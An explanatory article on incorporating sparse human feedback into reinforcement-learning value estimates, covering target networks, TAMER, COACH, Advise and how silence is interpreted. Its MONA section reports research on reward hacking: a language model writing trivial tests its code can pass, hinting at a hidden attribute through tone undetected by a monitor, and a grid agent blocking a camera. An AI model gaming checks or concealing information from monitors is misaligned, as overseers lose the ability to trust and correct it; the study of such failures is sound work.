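# Incorporating sparse human feedback into value estimates in interactive reinforcement learning

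## Background: value estimates, target networks and a human who evaluates only some states

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program or a robot) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person who watches the agent learn and gives it feedback. The person might score an action, call it good or bad, suggest a better one, or take over the controls. Because people tire and an agent may need many thousands of steps to learn, this feedback is sparse, meaning that it covers only a small share of what the agent does. The agent must still estimate the value of every situation in which it has a choice, including those the person has not commented on.

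### States, values and targets

The examples use a corridor of five cells, S1 to S5 from left to right. Each cell is a state, a description of the situation that contains everything the agent needs to choose an action. In the first four cells the agent has two actions, left and right. Each moves it one cell, except that moving left from S1 leaves it where it is. An episode, which is one run of the task, ends when the agent reaches S5. After every action the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. The reward is always zero unless an example states otherwise, so any difference in value between left and right has to come from human feedback.

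A policy is the agent's rule for choosing. It assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. A good policy does not chase the largest next reward but the largest return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, fixes how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the corridor γ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight.

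The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If arriving in S5 paid a reward of 1, the best policy would be to move right in every state, and the correct Q-values for moving right would be 1 in S4, 0.9 in S3, 0.81 in S2 and 0.729 in S1. Moving left in S4 would be worth 0.81, because the agent would reach S5 two steps later. An agent with these Q-values needs no further plan, since it can simply take the action with the higher value in its current cell.

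The numbers also hang together. Each equals the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the best value available one step later. This relation is the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, E is the average over any randomness in the environment (the corridor has none), and the star marks values under the best possible policy.

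Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the early 1990s, turns the equation into a rule for revising estimates. After each step the agent computes a temporal-difference (TD) target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), from its own current estimates, and moves the old value part of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(y − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far the agent moves its old estimate toward the TD target. Suppose the agent moves right from S3 to S4 and receives no reward. Its estimate for that move was 0.2, and its best estimate in S4 is 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the TD target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and with α = 0.5 the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.54 − 0.2) = 0.37. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before the episode ends, but an error in the estimate for S4 also causes an error in the estimate for S3.

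### The replay buffer and the target network

The corridor's values fit in a table with eight entries, one for each action in each of the four cells where the agent can move. A video game has too many possible screens for a table, so deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs its Q-values. The part of the agent that holds the value estimates, whether a table or a network, is called the critic.

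Neural networks and bootstrapping work badly together without further changes. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described a version that worked, the deep Q-network (DQN), trained on 49 Atari games using only the pixels and the score. It reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Two additions to Q-learning provided much of the stability, and both are now standard.

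The agent stores each step in a replay buffer as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and learns from small random batches of stored steps rather than from the latest one. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew batches of 32. They gave three reasons for using a buffer. It lets the agent reuse a step in many updates, it avoids training on consecutive steps, which are very similar, and it keeps the training data from shifting with every change of policy. Without it, an agent that had just come to prefer moving left would train only on steps from the left-hand side of its world.

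The replay buffer is awkward for an agent with a human teacher because it samples all stored steps with equal probability and overwrites the oldest first. If 30 of a million stored steps carry a human judgement, only about one in a thousand batches of 32 will contain any of them.

The other addition is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic used only to compute TD targets. It addresses a problem caused by generalisation. An update to a table can raise the value of moving right in S3 without changing the values for S4, but an update to a network usually can't, because the two cells have similar representations. Raising the estimate for S3 therefore tends to raise the estimates for S4 too. Since the target for S3 depends on S4, the target also rises and the estimate follows it. As this repeats, the values may oscillate or diverge. Computing the targets with a delayed copy keeps them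 fixed for a while as the critic approaches them.

Two rules for refreshing the copy are in use. DQN follows the simpler one: after every C updates, copy all the critic's weights into the target network, and in between leave it alone. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the periodic copy with a slow average, which they applied after every update:

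new target weights = τ × critic weights + (1 − τ) × old target weights

with τ far below 1. Their value was 0.001. If the critic stood still, the target network would need 693 updates to close half the gap. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Phased Actor* (2024) sets the two rules side by side under their usual names, "hard" and "soft", and gives 5% as an example of a soft step; at that rate half the gap closes in 14 updates.

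In the corridor, suppose the critic's value for moving right in S4 jumps from 0 to 1 while the target copy still holds 0, and no other move in S4 has a higher value. Under the hard rule, the TD target for moving right in S3 stays at 0 until the critic is next copied, then jumps to 0.9. Under the soft rule with τ = 0.1, the target copy's value rises to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 over the first three updates, and the TD target for moving right in S3 rises to 0.09, 0.171 and 0.244.

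Lillicrap and colleagues worked on simulated physical tasks such as balancing, grasping and walking, where the actions are continuous forces rather than choices from a short list. Their agent therefore has a second network, the actor, which proposes actions for the critic to judge. They kept delayed copies of both networks, called target networks, and found that they needed both copies for consistent training. Without target networks, learning was very poor in many of the tasks. They acknowledged that the delay slows the spread of values from state to state, but in their experience the gain in stability far outweighed this.

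Researchers are still working on this trade-off, which Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) describe in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* as one between stability and recency. Their method eases it by concentrating updates on stored steps where the critic and its delayed copy largely agree. On a set of ten Atari games, the median gain in peak score was 38%, with less than 4% more computing time. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) argues that practitioners had little theory to guide the choice of update interval, and suggests refreshing the copy once the critic is close enough to its current targets instead of at fixed intervals. The soft rule has hardly changed in a decade, and *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) uses the 2015 form. With neural networks, neither the soft rule nor periodic copying guarantees stability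 in general.

The delay in updating the target network matters more for human feedback than for task rewards, because the agent will probably receive the same task reward again in the next episode, but the person may never repeat a judgement.

### A person who gives feedback

In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) list Cobot, a chat program in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, among the first systems of this kind. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or keeping quiet, and any user could reward or punish it with a typed command. Hugs and spankings, which were ordinary LambdaMOO commands, counted as weaker rewards and punishments. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues logged five months of these interactions in 2000. Cobot took 63,123 actions and received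 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. The average reward fell over the period because users grew bored with Cobot's habits and satisfied users tended to stop responding, not because Cobot was getting worse.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by using a mouse to send it rewards between −1 and 1. The robot was a plain Q-learning agent and treated these rewards like any others. All but one of the participants succeeded, but they did not use the rewards as the algorithm assumed. Nearly 70% of their rewards were positive, and many people rewarded objects that they wanted the robot to use next, although Q-learning treats a reward only as an evaluation of past actions. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) dropped the task's reward altogether and had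 the agent learn to predict the trainer's feedback, then choose the action with the highest predicted feedback. It cleared about 66 lines of Tetris in its third game, by which point several self-taught programs had not yet cleared any.

These systems all rely on evaluative feedback, a judgement of what the agent did. It may be binary, such as a click on plus or minus, or a score whose size shows how good or bad the action was. This feedback is easy to give, even for a teacher who can't do the task, but it gives the agent little information. In the corridor, "bad" after a move left is as useful as an instruction to go right, because right is the only other option. But Lillicrap and colleagues point out that a robot arm with seven joints, each allowed only three settings, has 2,187 possible actions, and "bad" rules out only one of them.

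Corrective feedback carries more information than a simple judgement. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, whether the person names a better action or pushes the robot into the right position. In an intervention, the human takes control, demonstrates an alternative action, and hands control back. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot hands and how to teach them, notes that even experts cannot supply corrections in every situation, but that they can still use simple judgements to discard bad examples before these spoil the training data.

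Recent work on physical robots relies heavily on interventions. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one such system, HIL-SERL, stores the steps of a human takeover in two replay buffers, one for demonstrations and one for the agent's own experience. A separate demonstration buffer can keep rare human input from being diluted among a million ordinary steps. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do, and keeps the human as a safety backstop. *OHP-RL* (2026) argues against treating interventions only as demonstrations or replay samples, and uses them to shape the policy's updates directly.

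Interactive reinforcement learning differs from the preference training of language models, probably the best-known use of human feedback. In preference training, people compare whole outputs, and *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) describes such rankings as the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers typically fit a reward model to a large collection of comparisons and then train the language model against it, so every finished answer gets a score. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person usually judges a single action while the agent is at work, and the next judgement depends on how the agent responds. The two overlap in some methods covered by *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), in which people compare one- or two-second clips of a simulated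 robot that is still learning.

### The missing values

DQN trained on a single Atari game for 50 million frames, about 38 days of play, which is too long for a person to give feedback throughout. In the cake-baking study, people gave about three rewards for every four actions, but the task had some 10,000 states, and a short session would never visit most of them. A more typical case might be an agent that takes 5,000 steps while its teacher evaluates 40 of them, fewer than one in a hundred.

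In the corridor, a person watches one run from S1 to S5 and presses "good" once, as the agent moves right from S3. One of the eight state-action pairs now has a judgement. The other seven are unevaluated states, a term that also covers actions within a state. The critic still returns a value for all eight. If it is a table that started at zero, the seven zeros can't be distinguished from judgements that those moves are worthless. If it is a network, the seven values depend on its initial weights and on how it generalises from S3.

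The agent can set these numbers in several ways instead of leaving them to chance. It can fit a human-feedback model to the judgements it has received and use it to predict what the person would have said about the other moves. It can bootstrap, calculating the value of moving right in S2 from the discounted value of S3, so that the effect of the single "good" spreads back towards the start. It can take a weighted average of the human's judgement and its own estimate, giving more weight to the human's judgement where there is one and otherwise relying on its own estimate. Or it can use reward shaping, which adds the human's signal to the task's own reward and lets ordinary Q-learning work out the values of the remaining cells.

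## What a human evaluation stands for: a reward, a value, an advantage or a label on an action

The person watching the corridor pressed "good" as the agent moved right from S3, and the program recorded +1. The right lesson for the agent depends on what the +1 represents. It could be a reward to add to later rewards, an estimate of all the reward that will follow from the move (a value), a comparison of the move with the agent's usual behavior (an advantage), or a label marking right as the correct action in S3. Researchers have built algorithms on all four interpretations. The choice affects, among other things, whether the agent may bootstrap from the feedback.

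*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares interpretations of human feedback and cites experiments with synthetic feedback in which convergence depended critically on whether the algorithm assumed the right kind of feedback. The paper adds that the kind of feedback may vary between tasks and between trainers, and that instructions to the trainer can change it.

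### A reward to add up over time

The simplest approach puts the human feedback f where the environment's reward would go:

y = f + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Treating an evaluation as a reward assumes that the person judges each step on its own merits and leaves the agent to work out the consequences. If so, bootstrapping is both valid and necessary, because the evaluations don't account for what happens later.

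Suppose the person wants the agent to reach S5, and gives +1 for every step right and nothing for a step left. Starting from S2, the walk to the end earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. But the agent could also step right to S3, go back to S2, and repeat this for ever. It would then collect +1 on every second move:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The loop earns almost twice as much as finishing. Going on to S4 and pacing between S3 and S4 earns even more, at 5.74. In S4 the agent turns back because turning back is worth 4.74 and finishing is worth only 1. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since this is the best policy for the rewards it received.

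A discount factor below about 0.62 removes the problem by making it better to finish from S4. Criticism can also remove it. If every leftward step receives −1, the loop between S2 and S3 is worth only about 0.53. But the criticism has to be reliable. Finishing from S4 is better only if the average penalty for a leftward step is more than 0.71, so the pacing returns if the person overlooks three in ten of these steps and silence counts as zero.

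People also tend to praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more positive than negative reward, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment. This tendency can create loops of behaviour that earn net positive reward each time the agent repeats them, which Knox and Stone call "positive circuits".

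To see how much damage such circuits do, they took 19 models fitted to the car trainers' feedback and had a learning algorithm maximise the predicted feedback at different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible driving with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

Those trainers had been teaching an agent that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have behaved differently with one that also considered future feedback. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment with 42 usable participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trained a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each robot a discount factor, γ, of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Between moves, the robot recalculated the values of all cells about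 40 times, so that any failure would come from the objective rather than slow learning. The share of robots that reached the water five times fell as γ rose. The difference from γ = 0 was significant at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at 0.7. Of the 42 learned reward functions, 35 contained a positive circuit.

The trainers did adapt, with most giving more punishment than reward at γ = 0.99 and above. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Each group had only seven to ten people, so the exact success rates are unreliable, but the trend agrees with the car experiment.

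Another remedy keeps the praise and the discount factor unchanged but has the agent treat the task as continuing, so reaching the goal returns it to the start and later rewards still count. If arriving in S5 put the corridor agent back in S1, moving right forever would earn 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, more than the loop's 5.26. When Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with usable data from 107 participants, they found no significant differences between the discount factors below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards without changing the best policy, can also remove loops.

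The continuing version worked because the robot could recalculate the whole maze. In larger tasks an agent can't do that and must concentrate on states near its current one. Knox and Stone tested such an agent at γ = 0.99. It took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the agent that recalculated everything. They suspect that praise was again the cause, because all values started at zero and cells where the robot had been praised therefore looked better than cells it had never visited.

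In another variant, they added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version of this variant, the agent that planned only locally did better than the thorough planner (p = 0.04), perhaps because the local planner was worse at finding the loops. They advised using a low discount factor in practical applications and leaving far-sighted learning from human reward to research.

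### A value that already includes the future

TAMER, the method that learned Tetris in three games, in effect sets the discount factor to zero. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, explain why immediate feedback might be enough. A person teaching checkers may condemn a move that loses no pieces, because they can see where it leads. The judgement then already covers the long-term effects, and the agent has no need to work them out through TD learning. It only has to fit a model Ĥ to the feedback and act on it:

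Ĥ(s, a) ≈ f, and the agent takes the action a with the highest Ĥ(s, a)

After each piece of feedback, the agent compares it with its prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. In fast tasks it spreads the feedback over several recent actions, since people take a fraction of a second to respond. The agent behaves as the person wants if its predictions rank the actions in each state as the person would, even if their sizes are wrong. In the corridor, feedback of +1 for right and 0 for left now leads the agent straight to the exit, because it compares 1 with 0 in every cell and ignores future praise.

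Descriptions of TAMER differ on what it learns. Zhang and colleagues list it among methods that treat feedback as a reward, while Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, consider it equivalent to learning the best policy's Q-values directly from the feedback. Both descriptions are right when the discount factor γ is zero, because the reward function and the value function are then the same, but the difference matters when γ is higher.

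A Q-value already includes future rewards, so an agent that treats it as an immediate reward and then bootstraps counts those future rewards twice. Suppose that reaching S5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.9, and the person marks every move with its correct Q-value. If the agent treats these marks as rewards, finishing from S4 gives it a return of 1. Moving left to S3 and then right again gives it 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 and puts it back in S4. The agent therefore learns to turn back instead of finishing, even though every mark is correct.

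A human evaluation treated as a value can still be used in bootstrapping if it replaces the estimate for the next state rather than the reward. If the human hasn't evaluated the move right from S2, its TD target is then 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct. This works only if the evaluations are on the same scale as the discounted return, which a button that always sends +1 doesn't ensure.

Looking only at immediate feedback also gives the person more work, because they have to teach the route and not just the goal. Knox and Stone tested this on robots that had learned the continuing maze successfully. They blocked the best route just before the goal, so the robots had to find another way. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, nine reached the goal. Only one of 14 did at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none below 0.9. In a second test, Knox and Stone started the robots in ten cells off the usual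 route, and 18 of the 19 robots trained at 0.99 reached the goal from every one. Different discount factors may have led robots to explore different cells during training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor as well as the first.

Another weakness of TAMER is that it assumes the person's standard stays the same. Knox and colleagues themselves doubted this in 2009. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall, for example, will first reward it for approaching the wall and later only for touching the circle. They suggested a model that favours recent feedback.

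MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, constructed a case in which praise made a TAMER robot unlearn correct behaviour. They wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to move forward. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once, it moved forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying. If the predictions were 5 for staying and 4 for moving, one reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.5 would reduce the 5 to 3, below the prediction for moving.

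### An advantage over the agent's current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action against what the agent normally does. The corresponding quantity is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average return from s under the agent's current policy. A positive advantage means that the action was better than usual.

In the corridor with a reward of 1 for reaching S5, suppose an agent always moves right except in S3, where it sometimes turns back. Moving right in S3 has a value of 0.9 however often the agent turns back, but the advantage of moving right shrinks as the agent does it more often. The advantage is 0.57 if the agent moves right 10% of the time, 0.14 at 50%, 0.02 at 90%, and zero once it always moves right. A person whose feedback reflects the advantage will praise the move warmly at first and later stop, as Cobot's satisfied users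 did.

To gather evidence that people judge like this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. The dog followed a script. In the first two runs, depending on the group, it was "bad" (it walked through the green), "alright" (it took a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third run, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The average rating for the first step of the third run was 9.8 in the bad group, −18.3 in the alright group and −10.8 in the good group. The bad group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

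So people praised or criticized the same step depending on what had come before. It is less certain that they report an advantage in the exact sense. If they did, the good dog, which had become worse, should have received the lowest average rating. The alright dog received it instead, even though it did what it had always done, which has an advantage of zero.

Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), has no critic. It changes the policy directly:

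change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The numbers θ control the policy, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in this direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. Suppose a single number θ sets the probability of moving right in S3 to 1 / (1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the probability is 50% and ∇ log π for moving right is 0.5. One "good" with α = 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

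If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this rule follows the gradient of the expected discounted return and converges to a local optimum. The same holds if the feedback differs from the Q-value by an amount that depends only on the state, so equal extra praise for every action in a state does not change the average update. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would need to look inside the agent to know its policy exactly. In practice, the trainer estimates the policy by watching the agent act.

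A result that holds on average can fail when feedback is sparse. For example, a generous person might give +1 for moving right in S3 and +0.5 for moving left, to an agent that moves right one time in ten. Over ten typical visits, the one move to the right contributes 0.9 to the change in θ and the nine moves to the left contribute −0.45, so the policy shifts toward moving right. If the person misses the one move to the right, all their feedback pushes the agent left.

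COACH also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so one judgement can affect several of them. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, though the trainer was one of the researchers. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the two that the researchers built up from parts.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH leaves out the discount factor, so if a trainer gives plain rewards, it behaves as though γ were 1. It might then choose a reward of 2 ten steps away over a reward of 1 now, although with γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth only 0.70. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges under both reward and advantage feedback,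 though possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point.

Their proof also implies that bootstrapping from advantage feedback does no harm but adds no information. E-COACH credits each action with the feedback on later actions as well, which would count the future twice if the feedback were a value. Later advantages, however, average zero as long as the agent keeps to the policy that the person was judging. An advantage also can't serve as a Q-value by itself, because it gives only the distance above or below V(s), and the agent has to get V(s) from somewhere else.

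The judgement also goes out of date when the policy changes, so reusing it from a replay buffer is awkward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes Deep COACH, which uses a neural network as the policy and stores short stretches of behaviour that each end in a judgement. When it reuses a stretch, it reweights each action by how much more or less likely the current policy is to choose it than the old one was. This corrects for the changed frequency of the actions, but the stored judgement is still relative to the old policy.

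Even so, in the video game Minecraft, an agent using only the screen image learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, each in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 judgements. Its behaviour occasionally got worse after updates from old experience, but it usually recovered. Two of the authors were the trainers, and they left tests with untrained users to later work.

### A label on the action

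"Good" may also mean simply that the action was correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, built their 2013 algorithm Advise on this reading. They assume that the person knows the best action, but that each judgement reaches the agent correctly only with probability C, the consistency of the feedback. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

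C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98.5%. A "right" and a "wrong" cancel out and leave 50%, the same as no feedback. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the probability stays at 50% however many arrive.

If only one action in each state can be optimal, a label on one action is also evidence about the others. Suppose moving right in S3 has received two "rights" and one "wrong", and moving left has received one "wrong". The weight for right is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and the weight for left is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the feedback implies a 94% probability that right is optimal. Advise then multiplies each action's probability by the agent's own estimate from the task's rewards and normalises the results. If the agent's estimate for right were 30%, the combined probability would be 87%. Where there are no labels, Advise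 leaves the agent's estimate unchanged.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured its gain over unaided learning as a share of the highest possible total reward. With perfect feedback after every action, the gain was 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 when the agent received the same feedback as extra reward. With feedback on half the actions and a consistency of 0.8, Advise still gained more than the extra-reward method in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but less in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

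In these experiments too, agents that treated feedback as reward could get stuck in endless loops, as in the corridor, when the feedback was infrequent or inconsistent. To prevent this in Frogger, the researchers had to keep the reward for a "right" down to 1. Pac-Man moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until a nearby ghost drove him off.

Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned barely faster than without feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games but is risky with few labels, because the agent then treats a single mistaken "right" as proof.

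Labels fail when several actions are equally good. Griffith and colleagues avoided this by subtracting 10 points from all but one of the optimal actions, which is possible in a simulation but not in most real tasks. Labels can also mislead when people reward improvement. If the owner of a bad dog praises the detour three times, Advise with C = 0.8 assigns a 98.5% probability to the detour being optimal, and three later criticisms only lower it to 50%.

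A label is not an amount of reward, so there is nothing to discount or add up. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH also learns from labels coded as 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other, but in their proof the correct policy collects 1 at every step forever. In the corridor, which ends at S5, this coding is the same as the praise that made pacing worth 5.26 and finishing worth 2.71. The result therefore doesn't carry over to tasks that end at the goal, unless the 1s continue afterwards.

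Chisari and colleagues avoid the problem by using judgements as weights for imitation. Their robot learns to repeat its own actions, with weight 1 where the teacher was satisfied and weight 0 where the teacher was not. Actions that the teacher corrected get extra weight because they are rare. For a single action, the update has the same form as COACH's, with the weight in place of f, but the weight is never negative, so bad actions are left out of training and do not push the policy away from them. The method uses no reward function or value estimates, so it cannot improve on behaviour that the teacher finds acceptable.

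### Approval that looks ahead for the agent

Work on the safety of more capable systems has returned to the idea that an evaluation can replace the agent's own calculation of the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means that the agent maximises only what it receives for the current step:

immediate reward + approval

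Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves later prospects. As in TAMER, the discount factor is zero and there is no bootstrapping.

The purpose is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The loop in the corridor is a simple case. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with multi-step plans that no overseer would recognise as harmful. If later rewards can't influence the current choice, training gives the agent no reason to prepare such a plan.

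MONA was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, with the same rewards for both methods in each. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for code that passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could easily pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

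In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to notice. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality. The monitor's penalty mattered little. When the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, the ordinary model still concealed the nationality. The difference between the two models therefore came from cutting the link between the two steps and owed little to the quality of the oversight.

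In the third setting, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. The researchers took the approval from the values of a policy that behaved as intended and added varying amounts of noise. Agents that looked only one step ahead never learned to block the camera, and blocking became more likely as the horizon grew. But with noisier approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Knox and Stone's discount factor posed a similar trade-off between keeping the agent from exploiting the feedback and letting it find a way round an obstacle.

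The source of the approval was critical. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its text. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

Language models, automatic tests and calculated values took the overseer's place in these experiments, and no person gave live feedback. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, and it loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers don't recommend it for current systems. A human overseer also faces a more practical difficulty, because without bootstrapping the agent learns nothing from a step that receives neither reward nor approval, however well the episode ends. The researchers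 suggest, among other things, training a model to predict the approval.

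## What to assume where the human has said nothing

A model that predicts a person's approval learns from the feedback the person gave, so its designer must decide how to treat steps that received none. The agent could record each of these steps as a score of zero, as tacit approval or as missing data, and the choice changes the values it learns.

### Three meanings of silence

In the corridor, suppose the critic treats feedback as a reward and its best value in S3 is 1. The agent moves right from S2 to S3 while the person says nothing. The TD target is the feedback plus 0.9 × 1, so it depends on what the agent records for the silence:

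| Meaning of silence | Feedback recorded | TD target for moving right in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A score of zero | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tacit approval | +1 | 1.9 |
| Missing data | none | unknown, so the old value stays |

Scoring silence as zero ranks it below praise and above criticism, so it isn't neutral. Suppose an agent predicts immediate feedback, as TAMER does, and its estimate for moving right in S3 has reached 1. The person is satisfied and stops giving feedback, as Cobot's users did. With a learning rate of 0.5, three silent visits lower the estimate to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. If moving left has an estimate of 0.2 because it was once rewarded by mistake, the agent now rates it higher than moving right.

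Under tacit approval, which counts silence as +1, the estimate stays at 1. But if the person looks away while the agent moves left, that move also receives +1, and the agent can no longer tell the two moves apart. Tacit approval is more reasonable when the person watches every step and can take over at any moment. But proxy value propagation, a method built on such takeovers, still leaves steps without an intervention unlabelled and sets their values by bootstrapping.

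Treating silence as missing data leaves both estimates unchanged. This is right if the silence has nothing to do with the action, for example because the phone rang, but it discards information if the person chose to stay silent.

### Trainers who speak only to praise

Many dog trainers hand out treats for good behaviour and rarely punish. A dog trained this way can learn that no treat means a mistake. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this observation into a model of the trainer. The trainer first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. After an action that seems correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. After one that seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise criticises it. It follows that

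P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose a trainer in the corridor misjudges 10% of moves, praises nine in ten that seem correct and criticises one in ten that seem wrong. Then ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, and silence follows 18% of correct moves and 82% of wrong ones. If the agent initially considers left and right equally likely to be correct, one silence after a move right lowers the probability that right is correct from 50% to 18%, and a second lowers it to about 5%. An explicit "good" after the first move would have raised it from 50% to 90%, so silence from this trainer is nearly as informative as explicit feedback.

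If the trainer instead criticises mistakes and ignores success, silence raises the probability that the action was correct from 50% to 82%. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, the probability stays at 50% and silence is missing data. With four possible actions, silence from the praising trainer lowers the probability that the chosen one is correct from 25% to 7%, but the agent still has to find out which of the other three is correct.

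Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) needs to know the trainer's μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, and the wrong values can do serious harm, because the agent may then take silent disapproval for consent. Inferring SABL (I-SABL) estimates them during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer stayed silent there after correct and incorrect actions. In each situation it then picks the action with the highest value of

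α × (times praised − times criticised) + β × (times met with silence)

The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β is positive if this trainer's silence suggests a correct action, and negative if it suggests a mistake.

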